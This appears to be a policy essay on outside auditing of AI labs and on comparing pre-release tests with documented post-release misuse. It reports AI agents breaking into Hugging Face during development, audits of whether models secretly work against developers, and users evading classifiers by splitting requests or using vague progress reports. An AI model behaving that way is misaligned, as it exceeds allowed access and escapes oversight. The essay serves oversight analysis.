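Testing a model can't reveal a failure in how the company runs it. For nearly a year, Anthropic's biological classifiers weren't running on the platforms its contractors used. SecureBio could have tested every Claude model in that period without noticing the gap. To find it, someone would have had to compare Anthropic's commitments with the settings on its systems, which is an auditor's job.

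Outside auditing gained support in 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team to oversee those controls
- independent assessments by an outside party
- a board committee that receives reports from both the internal and the outside evaluators

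The fourth could make the third more useful, because an auditor who reports to the board doesn't depend on the executives whose decisions are under review. But the accord is voluntary and weakly worded. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies "believe" each "should" put the controls in place. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, although the accord leaves open turning its steps into law.

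State legislators have taken up auditing too. Illinois' Senate Bill 315 deals with outside audits of AI developers, and California's Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a public registry of AI auditors. A registry would help people see who the auditors are but wouldn't by itself give auditors access to a company's records. In practice, that access still depends mostly on what each company agrees to.

### What the companies have done since September

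In September, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, whose staff would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. By late November, both companies had made agreements.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six people, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can criticize these redactions in public without revealing what was removed.

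OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; no veto over findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
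| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, among other work | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Agreed access within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
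| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

Little of this work concerns misuse. All four of OpenAI's assessments focus on how models behave during training and inside the company, and none covers biology or help for criminal hackers. Anthropic works with a misuse specialist, SecureBio, but gives it the lowest of three tiers of access, at which evaluators need permission to publish. The company says it will consider more access after the current review.

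Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to prevent harm that happens during development, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This explains the emphasis on alignment. Criminals mostly have to wait for a release, so a test just before it suits misuse better. But misuse risk also depends on whether classifiers are running, who gets exemptions and how well the company guards the model against theft, and an embedded evaluator could check all of those.

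OpenAI's programme also falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the full report.

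Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same report that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) accepts both points in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and welcomes the choice of assessors, but says that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment.

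The assessors had not yet published their reports when OpenAI made its announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that same week over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Unlike an embedded assessor, a state that sues a company can ask a judge to order it to hand over documents.

### Why companies restrict access

Companies have some good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A model without guardrails is more dangerous than the version ordinary customers get, and each tester with access gives thieves another possible way to reach it. OpenAI planned to recommend security controls to outside testers for its riskier Astra tests. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models even from METR. It also says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some,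 such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

A delay before publication is often reasonable. In September, OpenAI set out principles for assessors that allow time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). If SecureBio had published its first findings on 30 October, it might have told attackers where to look. But the delay should have a limit, or a company could keep postponing an embarrassing report by never finishing the repair.

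Trade secrets are a harder case, because the same information can be commercially valuable and essential for judging risk. An assessor who wants to know why a model is good at virology needs to know what biological data the company trained it on. The company can keep that data from rivals and still share it with an assessor who has agreed to keep it confidential. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company later became more open.

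OpenAI's rules for interviews are the most questionable. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents a careless remark from becoming a published finding. But an employee who thought managers had ignored a worrying biology result might well keep quiet, knowing that those managers would hear about the conversation.

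Assessors can partly make up for such limits by disclosing them. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to explain its conditions was essential to the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers know that something is missing even if they don't know what it is.

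### Too few people and too little time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so the researchers propose a common way to describe levels of access. If companies used it, readers could see when two "independent" tests of similar models were done under very different conditions.

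Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). With so little time and so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

METR's team at Anthropic has more time but may have a similar problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compared them with the large teams of examiners who work inside big banks. Six people can find serious problems if they choose well where to look, but they can't give much assurance about the parts they don't examine.

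Hiring a large firm would provide more people, but it may have other business with the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess. Following that advice would exclude many of the firms large enough to do the work and leave much of it to a few nonprofits such as METR, which is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI.

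## Does the misuse seen after release match what was measured before it?

Even a well-run test can measure the wrong ability. A company might find that its model is poor at writing exploits and conclude that criminals would gain little from it, even though they would mainly use it to sort stolen data. To catch such mistakes, NIST asks developers in Practice 4.1 to compare test results with real observations of "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. This comparison is a form of calibration, which means working out how much real harm tends to accompany a given test score. NIST also suggests keeping a record that compares past risk predictions with what the proxy models did.

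Much of the public evidence comes from companies' threat-intelligence reports.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some investigations began with a request that a classifier had blocked, and others began with internal searches or outside tips. Investigators then linked related accounts, studied how they were being used and banned them. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so their number doesn't show how common misuse is.

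Five cases concern biology.

| Research | Claude's help | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible | Editing research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Planning studies, analysing data, editing | Confined the work to two weaker models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Drafting a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
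| Venom toxins | Building a catalogue and design software | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins | Design work and deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

All five involved people evading Anthropic's regional restrictions. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful purposes.

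Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody openly announces a plan to build a weapon (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The scientists may not know the purpose of their work, so even an honest answer from a user might not reveal whether the work is for a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

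Intent was much clearer in the cyber cases. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt any that was detected. A lone activist using stolen access keys pursued 42 targets, many connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

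All these attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except one case of illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers to train another model.

### What OpenAI and Google found

The cases OpenAI published in 2026 include many scams and influence operations. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams and covert propaganda, among other cases. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) adds that the cases included fake legal services and a state-linked harassment campaign. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate operation that was built around a supposed think tank and seems to have reached few people. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting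 AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

Google's reports focus on hacking, and their tone changed during the year. In February, Google saw no "paradigm shift" among state-backed hackers, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. By September, it was describing a campaign in which AI agents could steal thousands of login credentials in six hours, according to Financial Express's *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). Financial Express also reported that people were still involved in attacks and that many of the techniques were experimental. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

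### Scientists where the tests expected novices

OpenAI's High threshold and the laboratory trial in Massachusetts both concern novices, but the people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, several with links to state research programmes. They also don't fit well with NIST's three example profiles, which describe attackers outside governments.

Companies may still have been right to worry about novices. A search of accounts linked to state institutions will mostly find scientists, whether or not scientists pose the greatest danger. Novices who openly ask for help with a weapon are also the easiest for classifiers to stop, so their cases may never be interesting enough to publish.

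The cases do show that trained scientists want this help enough to evade restrictions for it. They mostly used Claude to plan, analyse and write, whereas the novice trial measured whether people could do the laboratory work. A better test for this group would give scientists a harmless project and measure how much time the model saves them and whether it improves their plans. Opus 5 needed only an hour for a grant application, but an application doesn't show that the experiment would work, and nobody knows how long the applicant would have taken alone.

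The bird flu case offers a rough check. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that the models gave mainly clerical help, which fits its view that neither model can do expert-level biology research. But the same company made both judgements, and investigators who already think a model is weak may be quicker to call its help clerical. An outside biologist could test for this bias by reading the messages without knowing which model wrote them.

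Anthropic also designed its biological classifier around novices, to keep them from information about known weapons with catastrophic potential. The classifier therefore let most of the toxin work through. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably determine intent in such technical work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

### Do the cyber cases match the tests?

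Attackers did use several of the abilities that companies test.

| What attackers did | Nearest test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws that a software update had just fixed | ExploitGym | The test describes the flaw, while attackers' agents work it out from the update |
| Looked for unknown flaws in security products | Tests for zero-days | Few |
| Moved through a victim's network | The Last Ones, Zero Energy | The practice networks have no security staff |
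| Rebuilt malware until security products missed it | Irregular's evasion challenges | Attackers could keep trying before they used it |
| Attacked many organizations at once | No close match | The tests score success at each task, not the number of victims |

Of the misuse seen after release, the search for unknown flaws most closely matches what companies tested for. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI agents examine network equipment around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. This case supports the companies' decision to test for this ability.

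But most of the attacks relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Anthropic thinks the larger danger is that attackers can work faster, against more targets and with fewer people. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, made much the same point about Google's November findings in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

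A test can miss harm that comes from a model increasing the number of attacks. Suppose a gang has the staff to attack 10 hospitals a year and succeeds 1% of the time, or once every ten years on average. A model that is no more skilled than the gang but does most of the work lets it attack 200 hospitals a year. The gang now succeeds twice a year on average, but a test that compares success per attempt would show no uplift because the rate is still 1%. OpenAI's Critical threshold emphasizes hardened systems, so it would also miss this increase if none of the hospitals was hardened.

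The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, a result that a company could usefully compare with a score on a practice network. The comparison would be rough, because the activist chose the targets and directed the agents. It also couldn't show uplift without a similar group of attackers who had no model, since some attackers, such as ShinyHunters, were already known for large thefts.

### Fraud and influence

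Some of the clearest misuse involves harms for which companies have less detailed test plans. In one case Anthropic reported, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. A refusal test of plainly harmful requests wouldn't have revealed this weakness. The weapons developers in the same report hid their aims by splitting the work across many conversations.

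The influence operations produced a lot of text, but most of it attracted little or no genuine attention. One network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 invented news sites, with little visible response. The operations that reached the most people had state radio or television to distribute their material. The others seem to have been stuck at distribution. A test of how persuasively a model writes would therefore overstate the danger from an operator without an audience, though it might be quite informative about a state broadcaster.

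### Missing cases

Published cases leave out any misuse that the company failed to detect. Anthropic discovered a Russian operation in the Central African Republic only after outside investigators tipped it off. In the chikungunya case, the users used a service that stored none of their conversations, which made the users harder to investigate. Careful attackers are the most likely to escape notice, so the published cases probably make attackers look less skilled than they are.

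Google's reports also draw on investigations by its security company, Mandiant, according to Financial Express. An investigator who starts from the victim's computers can find traces of AI use whichever company made the model, which gives Google a partial view of misuse beyond its own models. Biological misuse has no equivalent, since there may be no victim to investigate until an attack succeeds.

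The lack of cases involving Mythos is weak evidence that the model is safe, because few people could use it. Fable was available to the public, but Anthropic published its assessment of the underlying model only in June, so attackers had at most about three of the nine months to misuse it. Strong safeguards also push some users to other models. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. The platform in the chikungunya case used a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's figures can't show how much harm people did with other companies' models.

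Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to study, because their developers have no logs. A Chinese military researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude and also ran an open-weight model on an internal network. Anthropic knew about the open-weight model only because the researcher connected it to the same project.

A rare catastrophe may also give no warning. In the invented example used earlier to estimate the effect of safeguards, attackers would succeed 0.2 times a year with an unprotected model and 0.065 times with a protected one. The chance of no success in nine months would be 86% with the first and 95% with the second, so nine months without one would be almost no help in telling which model people were using. Failed attempts would be more informative, but if a skilled group asked only ordinary-looking questions, nobody might recognize its attempts.

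### What a small number of incidents can mean

If a company finds few serious cases of misuse, it may be because few people try to misuse the model, safeguards stop most of those who try, or investigators miss the cases. More data could help show which explanations apply.

| Data | Few people try | Safeguards work | Detection is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts that prove to be harmful | Few | Many | Few |
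| Fake attackers planted by the company | Investigators find most | Investigators find most | Investigators miss many |
| Cases that victims or police find first | Few | Few | Many |

The second row would need a team to open accounts and behave like attackers without telling the investigators. NIST recommends red-teaming detection systems from time to time, which could include such an exercise. A low count of real operations would be fairly reassuring if investigators had found 18 of 20 planted ones, but would mean very little if they had found only 2. Even after a good result, investigators could still be missing tactics the team didn't know to imitate.

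Comparing two separate sources gives another estimate of the total number of operations. Suppose a company's own systems find 40 operations and outsiders report 30, with 12 on both lists. The company's systems caught 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all operations, there were about 100, and 42 of them are on neither list. The true number would be higher if both sources tend to miss the same careful attackers, which seems likely.

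The 2026 cases fit a mixture of the last two explanations. Z.ai's retreat from Fable suggests that some safeguards worked, and the tip about the Central African operation shows that detection sometimes failed. No one can say how much each explanation contributed until companies publish figures like those in the table.

### From incidents back to tests

NIST recommends planning how misuse will affect later decisions about development and release. So far, the documented changes have mostly been to safeguards. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. It has also introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

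The clearest link between misuse seen after release and new tests is in conventional weapons, which OpenAI and Google don't track as a misuse domain in their main frameworks. Anthropic described six cases in a report, including a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and came back for help within hours of an apparently failed test flight. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, worked "in tandem" with the report to develop tests of whether models can locate people from fragments of information and engineer drones to hit moving targets. Models are making steady progress on these simulated tasks.

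Anthropic doesn't say whether the cases prompted the tests, but the two are closely related. Russian freelancers in one case were building attack drones, and the Chinese researcher's software ranked targets in Taiwan. Similar tests based on the cyber cases could give a model 50 practice companies to attack, a fixed budget and a security team to avoid, then count how many companies it broke into.
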